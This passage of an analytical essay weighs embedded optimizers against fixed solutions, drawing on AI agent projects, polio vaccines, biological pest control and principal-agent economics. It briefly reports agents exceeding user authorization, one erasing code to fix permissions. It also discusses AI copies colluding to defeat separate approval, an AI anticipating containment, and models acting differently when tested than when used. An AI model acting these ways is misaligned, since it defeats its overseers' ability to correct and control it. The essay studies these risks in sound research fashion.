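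The proposal rests on two hypotheses that its developers have not yet tested. One is that AI systems can do most of the engineering well enough to make workflows more reliable than improvised plans. The other is that people repeat one another's requests often enough to make that engineering worthwhile. Geambasu and colleagues also doubt that an automated team would think of something like the booking button, which changes how the user makes the request. A shared store would also be a target, since an attacker who got a malicious workflow into it could reach everyone who used it.

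### Agents that make fixed products

In the proposed store, the engineers are AI agents. They would design and test a workflow, and the user would run the finished product. AlphaEvolve used this arrangement for Google's scheduling rule, and the arrangement is spreading to ordinary software development.

The clearest examples are large projects in which agents worked over many steps to produce conventional programs that run without an agent. Geambasu and colleagues cite one from February 2026, in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents build a C compiler. In another project that year, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust.

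Agents also make workflows for other people to run. *DataFlow-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that assembles data-processing pipelines. People can edit the result, and a separate program checks that the steps connect and receive data in the right format. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) tests agents that write workflows for scientific computing. A powerful commercial model first wrote reusable instructions, and the researchers tested whether free models could follow them. They counted a workflow as successful if the planning software Pegasus accepted it, without running the workflow. Like the format checks in DataFlow-Harness, this test can catch a badly assembled pipeline but not a scientific mistake.

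In software, agents are becoming makers of fixed solutions more than parts of them. This fits the narrower claim that people mostly keep the optimizer out of what they deploy. It fits Veedrac's and Armstrong's worries less well than one might expect from systems this capable, since agents asked for a compiler wrote a compiler. But the people who ran these projects asked for conventional programs, so the results don't show what agents would build if asked only to make a company profitable.

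Other products still need a model while they run. A voice assistant, for example, has to interpret each sentence as it arrives, because nobody can write the customer's half of the conversation in advance. The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that companies usually place the model in such a product inside a workflow where people approve the important actions. Personal assistants with broad access to email and files are the main exception, because the agent itself is the product.

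An agent can also do damage while it is making something. Geambasu and colleagues cite failures, several of them from 2026, in which agents went far beyond what their users had authorized, including one that erased a body of code to solve a permissions problem. The harm from one such run can outweigh the time saved in many successful ones, so using agents reliably also requires backups, restricted access and supervision, even when the final product is fixed.

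For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about this supervision, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. The developers found the code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Passing tests gives much weaker assurance than the proofs behind seL4 and CompCert. People can keep testing a program that agents wrote, but they may start using it with less understanding of how it works than human authors would have had.

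## Living organisms as working parts: live vaccines and biological pest control

Health workers and farmers have long released living organisms, such as weakened viruses and predatory insects, that go on adapting outside anyone's control. AI developers have faced a similar choice for only a few years, in deciding how much freedom to give agents. The use of these organisms counts against the premise that people have solved most hard problems without embedded optimizers.

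Treating these organisms as embedded optimizers is an analogy that virologists and entomologists do not normally draw. It covers two different processes. An animal chooses actions during its life, as when a wasp inspects an insect and either lays an egg in it or moves on. A population evolves because some individuals leave more descendants than others, which requires no choices. Viruses can only evolve, while animals do both. Neither process clearly fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since evolution has no explicit objective and a wasp may follow simple rules without comparing options. But a wasp's behavior serves its own reproduction, and it helps farmers only because reproducing happens to kill a pest.

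### The oral polio vaccine

Albert Sabin's oral polio vaccine, which came into mass use in 1960, contains live poliovirus in a weakened form. *Monitoring the Risk of Type-2 Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Emergence* describes how it can protect a community and how it can go wrong:

1. The virus multiplies in a child's intestine and produces strong immunity there as well as in the blood.
2. The child sheds virus in stool, and people nearby can pick it up and become immune without receiving a dose.
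3. If many people in the area lack immunity, the virus can keep passing from one to another for a long time.
4. During this time it can lose the mutations that weakened it and start to paralyze people, as wild polio does.

Health workers also have an inactivated vaccine, which cannot evolve. It protects recipients from disease, but according to *Improvement of the qmosRT-PCR Assay and Its Application*, it produces too little gut immunity to stop them from catching the virus and passing it on. The live vaccine can protect people whom no health worker has reached, but only by spreading, which gives it the opportunity to evolve.

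The limits on this virus are part of its genome, and a copy that loses one of them often multiplies better in the gut. *Rapid emergence and transmission of virulence-associated mutations in the oral poliovirus vaccine* cites an earlier finding that 97% of people who received the vaccine for type 3, one of the three types of poliovirus, shed virus with a particular reversion mutation within two weeks. One such mutation rarely leads to an outbreak, but a component can evidently begin to lose its restrictions without any planning.

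The world had eradicated wild type 2 poliovirus by 2015, so in April 2016 the World Health Organization and its partners removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine. Children born afterward had little gut immunity to it. When vaccine-derived type 2 spread among them, health workers responded with live type 2 vaccine, which stopped outbreaks but also seeded new ones. Cases peaked at 1,082 in 2020, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread* counts 75 type 2 outbreaks, with 3,120 cases, between May 2016 and September 2023. The median outbreak had five cases, but the largest had 578 and was still growing.

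The numbers have since fallen. WHO's *Polio Global update 12Aug2026* (2026) gives these counts of paralytic cases, for all three types together:

| Year | Vaccine-derived | Wild |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 529 | 12 |
| 2024 | 463 | 99 |
| 2025 | 246 | 52 |
| 2026, to August 11 | 112 | 18 |

Wild polio cases are rare largely because of vaccination, so their rarity doesn't show that the vaccine does more harm than the disease. The Independent's *Malawi vaccinates a new generation of children against polio* reports that polio paralyzed hundreds of thousands of children a year in the early 20th century. Since 1988, wild cases have fallen by more than 99%, and the number of countries where the wild virus is endemic has fallen from 125 to two. Cases can also rise again quickly. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) later put the year's wild count at 48, including 42 in Afghanistan,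 where the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in 2024.

### Making reversion harder

Researchers responded to the type 2 outbreaks by redesigning the vaccine virus. The new strain, nOPV2, has five changes to its genome and first entered human trials in 2017, as *Is it time to switch to a formulation other than the live* recounts. The old strain could regain virulence by mutation or by recombination, in which two related viruses infecting the same cell swap stretches of their genomes. The changes address both routes:

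- The designers rewrote a stretch near the start of the genome, where the old strain's most important weakening mutation lay, so that no single mutation there would restore full virulence.
- They moved an element that the virus needs for copying itself to a position beside this stretch, and disabled the original further along. A virus that swaps the weakened stretch for a normal one therefore tends to lose the element too, and cannot multiply.
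- Two changes to the enzyme that copies the genome reduce copying errors and recombination.

Moving the element is an especially clever piece of engineering, because it makes the virus's ability to multiply depend on keeping the restriction.

*Genetic stabilization of attenuated oral vaccines against poliovirus types 1 and 3* reports that in clinical trials, nOPV2 produced immune responses no worse than those from the old strain and kept all its genetic changes. The paper also extends the design to the other two types of poliovirus. Health workers then gave about a billion doses of nOPV2 in 35 countries between March 2021 and December 2023, according to *Novel Oral Polio Vaccine Type 2 Use for Polio Outbreak Response*.

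At that scale, some viruses escaped the restrictions. *Higher stability of novel live-attenuated oral poliovirus type 2 (nOPV2)* examined 231 samples of the virus collected in Uganda in the year after a campaign. Most had kept the engineered changes, but one from sewage had lost all the important ones by recombining with related viruses at two points in its genome. Recombining twice gets around the relocated element because the virus can pick up a normal stretch at one end and a working copy of the element further along. This strain was about as damaging to nerves as wild type 2 poliovirus. It did not spread widely, probably because most people in the area were vaccinated.

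Researchers found several such double recombinants in the Central African Republic in 2023. According to *Emergence of vaccine-derived poliovirus strains from the novel oral polio vaccine*, they included the first nOPV2 revertants reported to the eradication program. Both investigations still found nOPV2 more stable than the old vaccine. Neither gives a reversion rate per dose, because a sample of sewage or stool doesn't show how many vaccinated children it represents.

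### Insects released against pests

Biological control, the use of one organism to suppress another, had its first famous success in 1888, when an imported beetle and a parasitic fly controlled an insect attacking California's citrus trees. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* reports that people have since released more than 2,000 species of natural enemies against about 400 invasive species. These releases partly or completely controlled 226 insect and 57 weed species, and had negative outcomes in ten cases.

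Most releases accomplish little. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* puts the failure rate at 74% (1,764 of 2,384) for natural enemies used against insects and other arthropods, and 62% for those used against weeds. Many of the organisms never become established. In Latin America, according to *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, people introduced 387 exotic species, of which 128 became established and 57 (15% of those introduced) significantly reduced a pest. The database behind these figures records no harm to other species from any of the 128.

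This success rate would be unacceptable in bridge building, but an insect that fails to control a pest usually just dies out, so little is lost by trying again. The harm figures are more doubtful. Ten cases among 2,000 species is half a percent, but that includes only damage that somebody noticed, and early programs rarely checked what happened to insects of no commercial value.

Around 1990 biological control practitioners shifted their attention from the benefits of releases to the risks, and introductions slowed. Scientists now commonly test a candidate in quarantine by offering it native species related to the pest, and reject it if it attacks too many of them. It is unclear how much this screening has reduced harm, because the worldwide totals don't separate releases before and after the change. A difference would also be hard to detect. Even if screening had no effect and one release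 in 200 did noticeable harm, there would be a 37% chance that a set of 200 releases did none. Screening is less useful for choosing species that will control the pest, because researchers have found little evidence that particular traits of natural enemies consistently predict success.

### A wasp that needed the pest

The cassava mealybug, a South American insect that stunts the cassava it feeds on, reached Africa by accident in the early 1970s. It reduced yields by roughly 80% in some regions, according to *Modelling cassava production and pest management under biotic and abiotic constraints*. In 1981 scientists released *Anagyrus lopezi*, a tiny South American wasp, and it has suppressed the pest there ever since. The female lays an egg inside a mealybug, and the larva eats its host from within.

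A standard model of predators and prey, the Lotka–Volterra equations, helps explain why this works. If H is the number of mealybugs per plant and P the number of wasps per plant, then

dH/dt = rH − aHP

dP/dt = caHP − mP

where r is the mealybugs' growth rate, a is the fraction of mealybugs that each wasp attacks per day, c is the number of new wasps from each attacked mealybug, and m is the wasps' death rate. The number of wasps holds steady only when H = m/(ca). Suppose 10% of wasps die each day, each wasp attacks 0.5% of the mealybugs per day, and each attack produces one new wasp. The balance is then 0.1/0.005 = 20 mealybugs per plant. Above 20 the wasps multiply, and below 20 they decline.

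The wasp population therefore behaves much like the integral term of a PID controller, growing as long as the pest remains above a target. The formula does not contain r, so if mealybugs bred twice as fast, their numbers would still balance at 20, with twice as many wasps. But nobody chose the target, which depends on the wasp's biology and is never zero, because the wasps would starve without mealybugs.

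The mealybug appeared in Thailand in 2008 and cut national cassava production by 27%. *Continental-scale suppression of an invasive pest by a host-specific parasitoid* documents the wasp's spread after its release there in 2010. By 2014 the wasp was present in 97% of affected fields across mainland Southeast Asia, where its numbers rose and fell with the mealybug's. On average it parasitized about 30% of mealybugs in the dry season, and the researchers knew of no harmful side effects. Their experiments on two cassava varieties suggest that it saves 5.3 to 10 tonnes per hectare. Farmers in the region also use insecticides, so the wasp may not account for all of the recovery. But *Biological control of an agricultural pest protects tropical forests* likewise found fewer mealybugs where more of them were parasitized.

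### A toad that did not

People had already moved cane toads from French Guiana to Puerto Rico to eat insects in sugar-cane plantations. According to *Skin resistance to water gain and loss has changed in cane toads*, people took 150 toads to Hawaii in 1932, then took 101 of those toads' descendants to northeastern Australia in 1935 to control cane beetles.

The toads did not control the beetles. The usual explanation is that the toads could not reach them, because adult beetles feed high on the cane and their grubs eat the roots underground. The toads found plenty of other food, so their numbers did not depend on the beetles. In terms of the model, the toads' growth barely depended on H, and nothing pushed the beetles toward any target or held back the toads when beetles were scarce.

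*Differences in morphology and in composition and release of parotoid gland secretion* reports that a female toad can lay up to 30,000 eggs at a time and that the toads have advanced across Australia by as much as 55 kilometers a year. Their skin glands produce a powerful poison. Australia had no native members of the toad family, according to *Invasive cane toads are unique in shape but overlap in ecological niche*. Local predators therefore had no history of dealing with the poison, and many that ate the toads died.

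The toads have also changed since their release. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* reviews differences in shape, physiology and behavior between toads from different parts of Australia. Many of these differences persist in offspring raised in captivity, which suggests that the toads evolved as they spread. Evolution made the problem worse, but the problem existed from the start. The first 101 toads already ate a wide variety of prey and carried the poison, and scientists could have discovered both facts before releasing them.

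### What people got in exchange for predictability

People used adapting organisms where reach and self-maintenance mattered more to them than predictability. Inactivated vaccine and insecticides were more predictable, but somebody has to inject each child or spray each field repeatedly. A live vaccine virus can spread from a vaccinated child to the neighbors, and the wasps released in 1981 have sustained their own population for decades without farmers having to buy more.

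In both fields, people then tried to limit what the organisms could do. Virologists re-engineered the vaccine strain, while entomologists, who mostly use unmodified insects, came to prefer species that can live on only a few hosts. A narrow diet limits a wasp much as a short list of permitted actions limits a controller, with the advantage that the wasp cannot easily remove the limit. The wasp is stronger evidence for embedding a part that adapts than the toad is against it, because the toad would have been a poor choice even if it had never evolved.

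Unlike BCOOLER, these organisms have no off switch. In 2016 health authorities could stop supplying type 2 vaccine, but they could not recall the strains already circulating. Biologists are still looking for ways to remove cane toads. *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Crossland, Haramura and colleagues, 2012) found that toad tadpoles find and eat newly laid toad eggs by following the poison in them. Traps baited with that poison removed nearly all the toad tadpoles from natural ponds and caught few native animals, but this method cannot clear a whole continent.

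Such traps work because tadpoles cannot recognize them as part of a plan to eliminate toads. A population might evolve to avoid the bait, but only over generations, which gives people time to notice and respond. An AI agent that plans ahead could anticipate an attempt to contain it, so a capable optimizer would probably be harder to recall than the record with organisms suggests.

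## Firms, markets and bureaucracies as solutions made of human optimizers

Unlike wasps released to control pests, people can understand a goal that an employer explains to them and work out how to pursue it in situations that nobody mentioned. The campaign against smallpox depended on this ability. The vaccine was not an optimizer, but it eradicated the disease only because thousands of health workers found outbreaks, traced the patients' contacts and worked out whom to vaccinate first.

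Those workers acted as embedded optimizers, and companies, markets and government departments also consist largely of people who plan and choose. These institutions are the most serious evidence against the premise that people have solved most hard problems without embedded optimizers, because societies use them for the open-ended problems that, according to Soares, require a plan containing a reasoner.

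### Why companies employ people

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist at all if prices can coordinate production. In a market, people move to a different task because it pays better, whereas a worker inside a company moves to a different department because a manager orders it. Coase answered that using the market has a cost, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Ten people who made a product purely by trading with one another might need 45 contracts, one for each pair, but they would need only nine if one of them employed the rest.

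An employment contract is also unusual in that the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits, and the employer decides the details later. Employers want this because they cannot forecast what they will need, and Coase thought companies would be unlikely to emerge without uncertainty. He added that the arrangement matters more for labor than for goods, since a buyer of goods can state the main items in advance. A restaurant can order 50 kilograms of flour for every Monday of the coming year, but it cannot write down now what its cook should do on the evening when the oven breaks and thirty guests arrive early.

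This closely resembles Soares's argument about the biologist. A contract that covered every possible evening would be impossibly long, and hiring a cook replaces most of it with an instruction to use good judgment. But in Coase's account, the employer makes the decisions and the worker obeys. His theory explains why someone must keep making decisions after the parties sign, but it doesn't show that the workers should make them.

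Some companies also grow for reasons unrelated to solving problems. Coase noted that a sales tax falls on trades between companies but not on the same transfers within one, which gives companies a reason to expand. He doubted that such rules explained why companies exist.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The argument for passing decisions down comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A central planner would need knowledge that exists only in scattered pieces, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to leave half empty. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and officials who turn it into statistics must ignore small differences of place and quality that may matter for a particular decision. Hayek believed economic problems arise only because of change, since people need no new plan while events match their expectations. He concluded that the "man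 on the spot" has to decide.

People on the spot still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices give them most of what they need. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce. If its price rises from $20 to $30 per kilogram, a manufacturer who can replace a kilogram of tin for $25 will do so, while another whose cheapest replacement costs $60 will keep buying tin. The remaining tin goes to the users who would find it hardest to replace, although neither manufacturer knows why the price rose.

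The part of a market that connects people is therefore very simple, and most of the optimizing happens inside the participants. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern's website, calls the market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". A company can hire a cleaning contractor, but the contractor still has to plan the work rather than auction it among the janitors. The essay also points out that large companies now use computers to solve planning problems with millions of variables. This weakens Hayek's argument wherever sensors and sales records capture the local facts. The argument still applies to unrecorded facts, like a customer's unspoken doubts about a supplier.

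A market need not behave like one optimizer, even if everyone in it optimizes. Suppose one deal would earn Ann $5 and cost Ben $1, while another would earn Ben $5 and cost Ann $1. A single owner of both businesses would accept both deals. Ann and Ben each refuse the deal that costs them money, so unless they bargain with each other, each misses a net gain of $4. Such failures waste money, but they also mean that the millions of planners in a market rarely carry out one plan.

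### Contracts with gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what each party should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. A worker paid for each box they carry across a room will normally walk around a vase in the way, even though nobody mentioned vases. Courts read some unwritten terms into the agreement, such as reasonable care, and custom supplies many others.

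Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in 2018. A designer who writes a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behavior, is much like an employer writing a contract, because neither can list everything that matters. Human contracts still work because law and culture fill the gaps, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would have no reason to avoid breaking a vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI that can connect its instructions to law and culture as people do.

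Language models trained on human writing can now describe many such customs well, which makes part of the problem easier. But an employee who knows that vases matter also has reasons to protect them, including conscience and the risk of losing the job. An AI may know a custom and still not follow it when its objective favors something else.

### A rule or a delegate

Economists use a small model to work out when a person with a task, called the principal, should hand it to somebody with aims of their own, called the agent. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the model to Bengt Holmstrom's 1977 work. In the simplest version, the right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, θ could be the share of a hospital's spare budget that ought to go to nursing this year. If the hospital spends a share y on nursing, its loss is (y − θ)².

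A fixed rule has to choose y without knowing θ. The best choice is 1/2, and the average loss is

∫ (1/2 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. A head nurse who knows θ could decide instead, but may want to spend more on nursing than the hospital does. If the nurse's preferred share is always higher by a bias b, the nurse chooses θ + b and the loss is b² every time. Delegation is better when b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29.

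Greater uncertainty favors the delegate. If θ can fall anywhere in a range of width w, the rule's loss is w²/12 while the delegate's is still b², so the delegate does better when b is below 0.29w. Doubling the range quadruples the rule's loss. In a hospital whose needs vary by only 0.2, the rule does better than any nurse with a bias above 0.058.

A delegate must also know something that the rule-maker does not. If the nurse learns θ only with probability e, and otherwise chooses 1/2 + b, the average loss is b² + (1 − e)/12. Delegation beats the rule only if b² is less than e/12. If the nurse has an even chance of learning θ, the bias must be below 0.20. A nurse who never learns θ and has any bias is worse than the rule.

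The hospital can also let the nurse choose freely up to a cap. Ball and Gao give the condition for the best cap when the agent is fully informed. In this example the best cap is 1 − b, which gives an average loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias | Fixed rule | Free delegate | Delegate with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
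| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, free delegation is slightly worse than the rule, but a nurse with a cap of 0.7 still does much better than the rule. The advantage disappears only at a bias of 0.5, where the nurse always spends the maximum, so the cap acts as a fixed rule.

Caps matter even more when the principal does not know the delegate's bias. Suppose 95% of delegates have a bias of 0.05, the other 5% have a bias of 3, and nobody can tell them apart. Free delegation loses 0.452 on average, more than five times as much as the rule. With a cap of 0.95, the average loss falls to 0.017, about a fifth of the rule's loss. A reliable limit can therefore make it reasonable to employ an optimizer whose aims are uncertain. The cap works here because the action is a single number and the delegate cannot change the limit. Both conditions also held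 for the settings BCOOLER could choose in its cooling plants.

### Taking advice instead of delegating

The hospital might prefer to ask the nurse for advice and make the decision itself, much as Karnofsky hoped people would use a tool AI. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for the agent's views, as long as their aims do not conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty.

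Advice does badly because a biased adviser has a reason to exaggerate, and the listener knows it. In the standard model of such advice, a nurse with a bias of 0.1 whose claims the hospital cannot check can credibly communicate no more than whether θ is above or below 0.3. The hospital then spends 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of the two ranges. When θ is exactly 0.3, the nurse wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the nurse has no reason to lie in either direction. The average loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from letting the nurse decide. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

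This result supports Gwern's view that people will turn advisers into agents, since they may gain by doing so even when time is not a factor. The result depends on the adviser having a stake in the decision and the principal being unable to check the advice. If developers could train an adviser as Drexler suggests, without rewarding it when its advice is followed, it would have much less reason to exaggerate.

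Ball and Gao add agents who have to make an effort to learn θ. Freedom to choose motivates these agents to investigate, but it also lets them skip the effort and choose their best guess. An uninformed nurse with a bias of 0.1 would choose 0.6. If the hospital forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.7, that nurse has to settle for one of the endpoints, so not investigating becomes less attractive. If the nurse picks 0.5, the hospital gets the choice it would have made without any information. With an unbiased nurse, a similar gap around 0.5 would hurt the hospital as much as the nurse. For a range of cost functions, Ball and Gao find that the principal therefore prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none.

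Agents generally get more freedom when they are better informed or their aims are closer to the principal's. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that both parts of this pattern can fail when the state θ can take only a finite number of values.

### What delegates cost

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) introduced agency costs. According to TheoryHub's *agency costs*, the paper defined them as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (giving the principal some guarantee of good behavior), and the loss that remains because the principal's and agent's interests differ.

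The owner of a restaurant chain might lose $60,000 a year because a manager buys from friends at high prices. A $20,000 audit and an insurance bond that costs the manager $5,000 could reduce this loss to $25,000. Agency costs would then total $50,000, down from $60,000. A second $20,000 audit that saved only another $10,000 would not be worth buying, so a sensible owner tolerates some disloyalty. Employers can accept this compromise because the remaining loss is usually small compared with the business.

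*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that paying for results can also draw effort away from the parts of a job that are hard to measure. One of its examples is the controversy over tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. A teacher on a fixed salary can divide the week as seems best between test practice and less measurable aims, such as curiosity. With a bonus for scores, every hour spent on curiosity costs the teacher money. The more strongly the teacher responds to money, the more the bonus distorts the teaching. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

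Doctors in Quebec provided a test in the opposite direction. Before 1999 the government paid most of them a fee for each service. It then offered an alternative, a fixed daily payment plus reduced fees. Étienne Dumont, Bernard Fortin and colleagues (2008) estimated how doctors who switched changed their work:

| Activity | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of billable services | −6.15% |
| Hours spent seeing patients | −2.57% |
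| Average time per service | +3.81% |
| Time on teaching and administration, which the old system did not pay for | +7.9% |

The doctors shifted from work that the fees had rewarded toward work that they hadn't. Longer appointments may mean better care, though they could also mean slower work. The doctors chose whether to switch, so those who never switched might have responded differently. The changes were fairly small, which suggests that the fees had influenced these doctors' priorities without replacing them. Stronger pressure can lead people to cheat. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on standardized tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year.

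The MH-96 flight controller had a similar weakness, because it adjusted itself according to a misleading signal. But a doctor knows what the fees are meant to achieve and usually cares about the patient too, so a poor measure distorts only part of the doctor's behavior.

### How institutions narrow discretion

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can also explain bureaucratic constraints. If an employer cannot measure the most important work, it can restrict what else employees may do with their time.

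Max Weber, the German sociologist, gave the classic account of such constraints in *Economy and Society* (1922). In his ideal bureaucracy, each office has a defined area of responsibility and a place in a hierarchy. Officials qualify by training, receive a salary, keep written records and apply general rules regardless of whom they are dealing with. They do not own their posts and cannot treat the office's money as their own. Weber likened the difference between such an organization and others to the difference between machine production and handwork.

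In the model, such rules give up some of an official's knowledge of θ to reduce the effect of b. A planning officer who must approve every extension under three meters high cannot favor a cousin, but also cannot refuse a low extension that would block a neighbor's only window. Legislators accept some bad decisions in unusual cases because the rules make ordinary decisions predictable and let a supervisor check them against the file.

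Weber thought bureaucracies were hard to control despite their rules. He observed that an established bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy, and that a minister is often an amateur compared with the trained officials. Officials can increase their advantage in knowledge by keeping what they know secret. People therefore had trouble supervising optimizers who knew more than they did long before anyone worried about AI, even though the officials were no more intelligent than their ministers.

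Organizations also divide decisions among several people. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that in large corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, some people propose decisions and carry them out, while others approve the proposals and monitor the results. Drexler's open agency model uses much the same division.

Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the British bank Barings, also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. He used an obscure account to hide his losses, which reached £827 million and bankrupted the bank in 1995. An ordinary colleague could probably have stopped him much earlier by controlling the records.

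### Rules and discretion in monetary policy

The delegate's bias caused all the trouble in the hospital example. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that discretion can do harm even if the delegate has exactly the public's aims. They described a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If it could commit to never building flood defenses there, people would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build.

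A central bank can face the same difficulty. In a simple version, unemployment is 5% when inflation π matches what people expected, and each extra point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point. The bank and the public agree that the ideal is zero inflation and 3% unemployment, so they both want to minimize

π² + (unemployment − 3)²

With zero inflation and no surprise, this loss is 0 + 4 = 4. If people expect zero inflation, the bank can create 1% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 4% and the loss to 2. But people learn to expect inflation, so the bank needs more of it to surprise them. The process settles at 2% inflation, where a further surprise would no longer reduce the loss. Unemployment is back at 5% and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8, twice the loss under a zero-inflation rule that the bank could not break.

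A biased delegate can help here. Ball and Gao cite Kenneth Rogoff (1985), who showed that society may gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stabilizing inflation than the public does. If the banker in this example gave inflation four times its normal weight, inflation would settle at 0.5% instead of 2%. In a more realistic model, the banker should not care only about inflation, because somebody still has to respond to unexpected recessions.

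John Taylor proposed a rule that responds to conditions. His formula of 1993 for the American central bank's interest rate is

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

where i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which output is above its trend. With 2% inflation and output on trend, the rate is 4%. If inflation rises to 4% and output to 1% above trend, it is 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%. Taylor's rule adds up measured errors multiplied by fixed constants, much like the proportional term of a PID controller, and it compares no alternatives.

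The formula matched actual policy from 1987 to 1992 quite closely, which suggests that a few lines could reproduce most of what a committee of experts did. Taylor still did not want central banks to follow it mechanically. The main departure from it in those years came after the 1987 stock market crash, when officials cut rates in response to an event the formula leaves out. The formula also fails in a severe slump. With no inflation and output 6% below trend, it gives a rate of 2 + 0 − 1 − 3 = −2%, but a central bank cannot push rates far below zero because people would hold cash instead.

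No major central bank sets its interest rate by a simple formula alone. Most governments instead set a goal in law, usually including low inflation, and leave a committee to pursue it with a limited set of instruments. Although a simple formula performs well in ordinary years, governments have kept an optimizer, the committee, to deal with unusual ones.

### Conditions that make human optimizers manageable

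Institutions are strong evidence against the first premise of the engineering reply as it stands. Business, scientific research and government are hard problems, and people address them with embedded optimizers despite agency costs, distorted effort and occasional disasters like the collapse of Barings. A defender could restrict the premise to machines, since nobody designed the human mind as a component. But Wentworth and Soares make claims about which plans work, and a plan can work because of the people in it.

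The same record supports the second premise, about cost. Organizations put much of their work into audits, separate approval, written files and limited mandates. These controls also work only under conditions that people usually meet but an artificial optimizer may not.

One condition is that each person has little power. An employee works perhaps 2,000 hours a year and needs other people's cooperation to do anything large. Even a dictator depends on thousands of officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A capable AI could run as many copies of itself at once as its computers allow, and the copies might cooperate more easily than Ann and Ben because they have the same aims. Fama and Jensen's separation of tasks gives little protection if one copy proposes a decision and another approves it.

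Employers also understand their employees because their minds are similar. An owner can guess that a manager might be tempted by money, comfort or status, and knows roughly how strong those temptations are. In the model, the owner therefore has a fair idea of b. Developers know much less about what a trained network would pursue in unfamiliar circumstances, so they are closer to the case where 5% of delegates have an extreme bias. Unlike employers, though, they can run the same network through thousands of simulated tasks before using it. This gives better evidence about ordinary behavior than any job interview, as long as the network acts the same way in tests as in use.

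Shared norms guide much behavior that contracts don't cover. Most people return a lost wallet or avoid knocking over a vase without calculating the penalty, which is why a company can operate with far less monitoring than its contracts would seem to require. The owner in Jensen and Meckling's model of the firm could not afford to audit a manager who looked for an advantage whenever no one was watching.

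When norms fail, the law can take a person's money or freedom. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, likens AI alignment to the standard principal-agent problem, but argues that many of the harder obstacles to using AI agents lie outside the agent. He asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract negotiated by machines, and whether a person should be liable for a document too long for anyone to understand. There must also be a way to establish whom an AI agent represents. Courts can hold an owner responsible, which gives the owner a reason to be careful, but a fine does not deter a system whose only use for money is in its task. Bryan points out that societies created the new legal institutions that large corporations once needed.

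Finally, people have usually had time to correct their organizations' mistakes. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes bankruptcy as a slow outer check on the plans that companies make internally. The check is crude because a bankruptcy reveals almost nothing about which of a company's decisions caused it. It works tolerably because companies mostly fail one at a time while their competitors keep operating. The essay also notes that companies cannot copy themselves, so even the best-run ones do not take over every industry. Software can be copied exactly, so good and bad methods spread equally quickly. If a thousand managers each have an independent 1% chance of a ruinous mistake in a given year, about ten companies fail that year. If a thousand companies use copies of one system with the same 1% chance, they may all survive for decades and then all fail at once.

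Bryan expects the benefits of AI agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years, because companies and governments change slowly. He wants them to loosen their procedures so the benefits arrive sooner. Some of those procedures, such as slow reviews of each new piece of software, also give people time to find a system's faults before a whole industry depends on it.

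## Whether the record shows inferior optimizers or only unavailable ones

People have employed human optimizers for thousands of years, but until recently they built very few artificial ones into machines. This may be because such components are worse than the alternatives, or because nobody knew how to make a good one. The difference matters for the engineering reply because a shortage of reliable optimizers would end once AI developers learned to build them.

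### Three hypotheses

At least three hypotheses fit the history:

- Inferiority: embedded optimizers usually make worse components than fixed artifacts and narrow controllers, even when engineers can get them to work as intended.
- Unavailability: embedded optimizers would often have made better components, but engineers could not build them, or could not make them reliable enough.
- Bounded-only: optimizers with a fixed objective and a narrow set of actions make good components, while open-ended ones do not.

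Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should shift someone between the first two:

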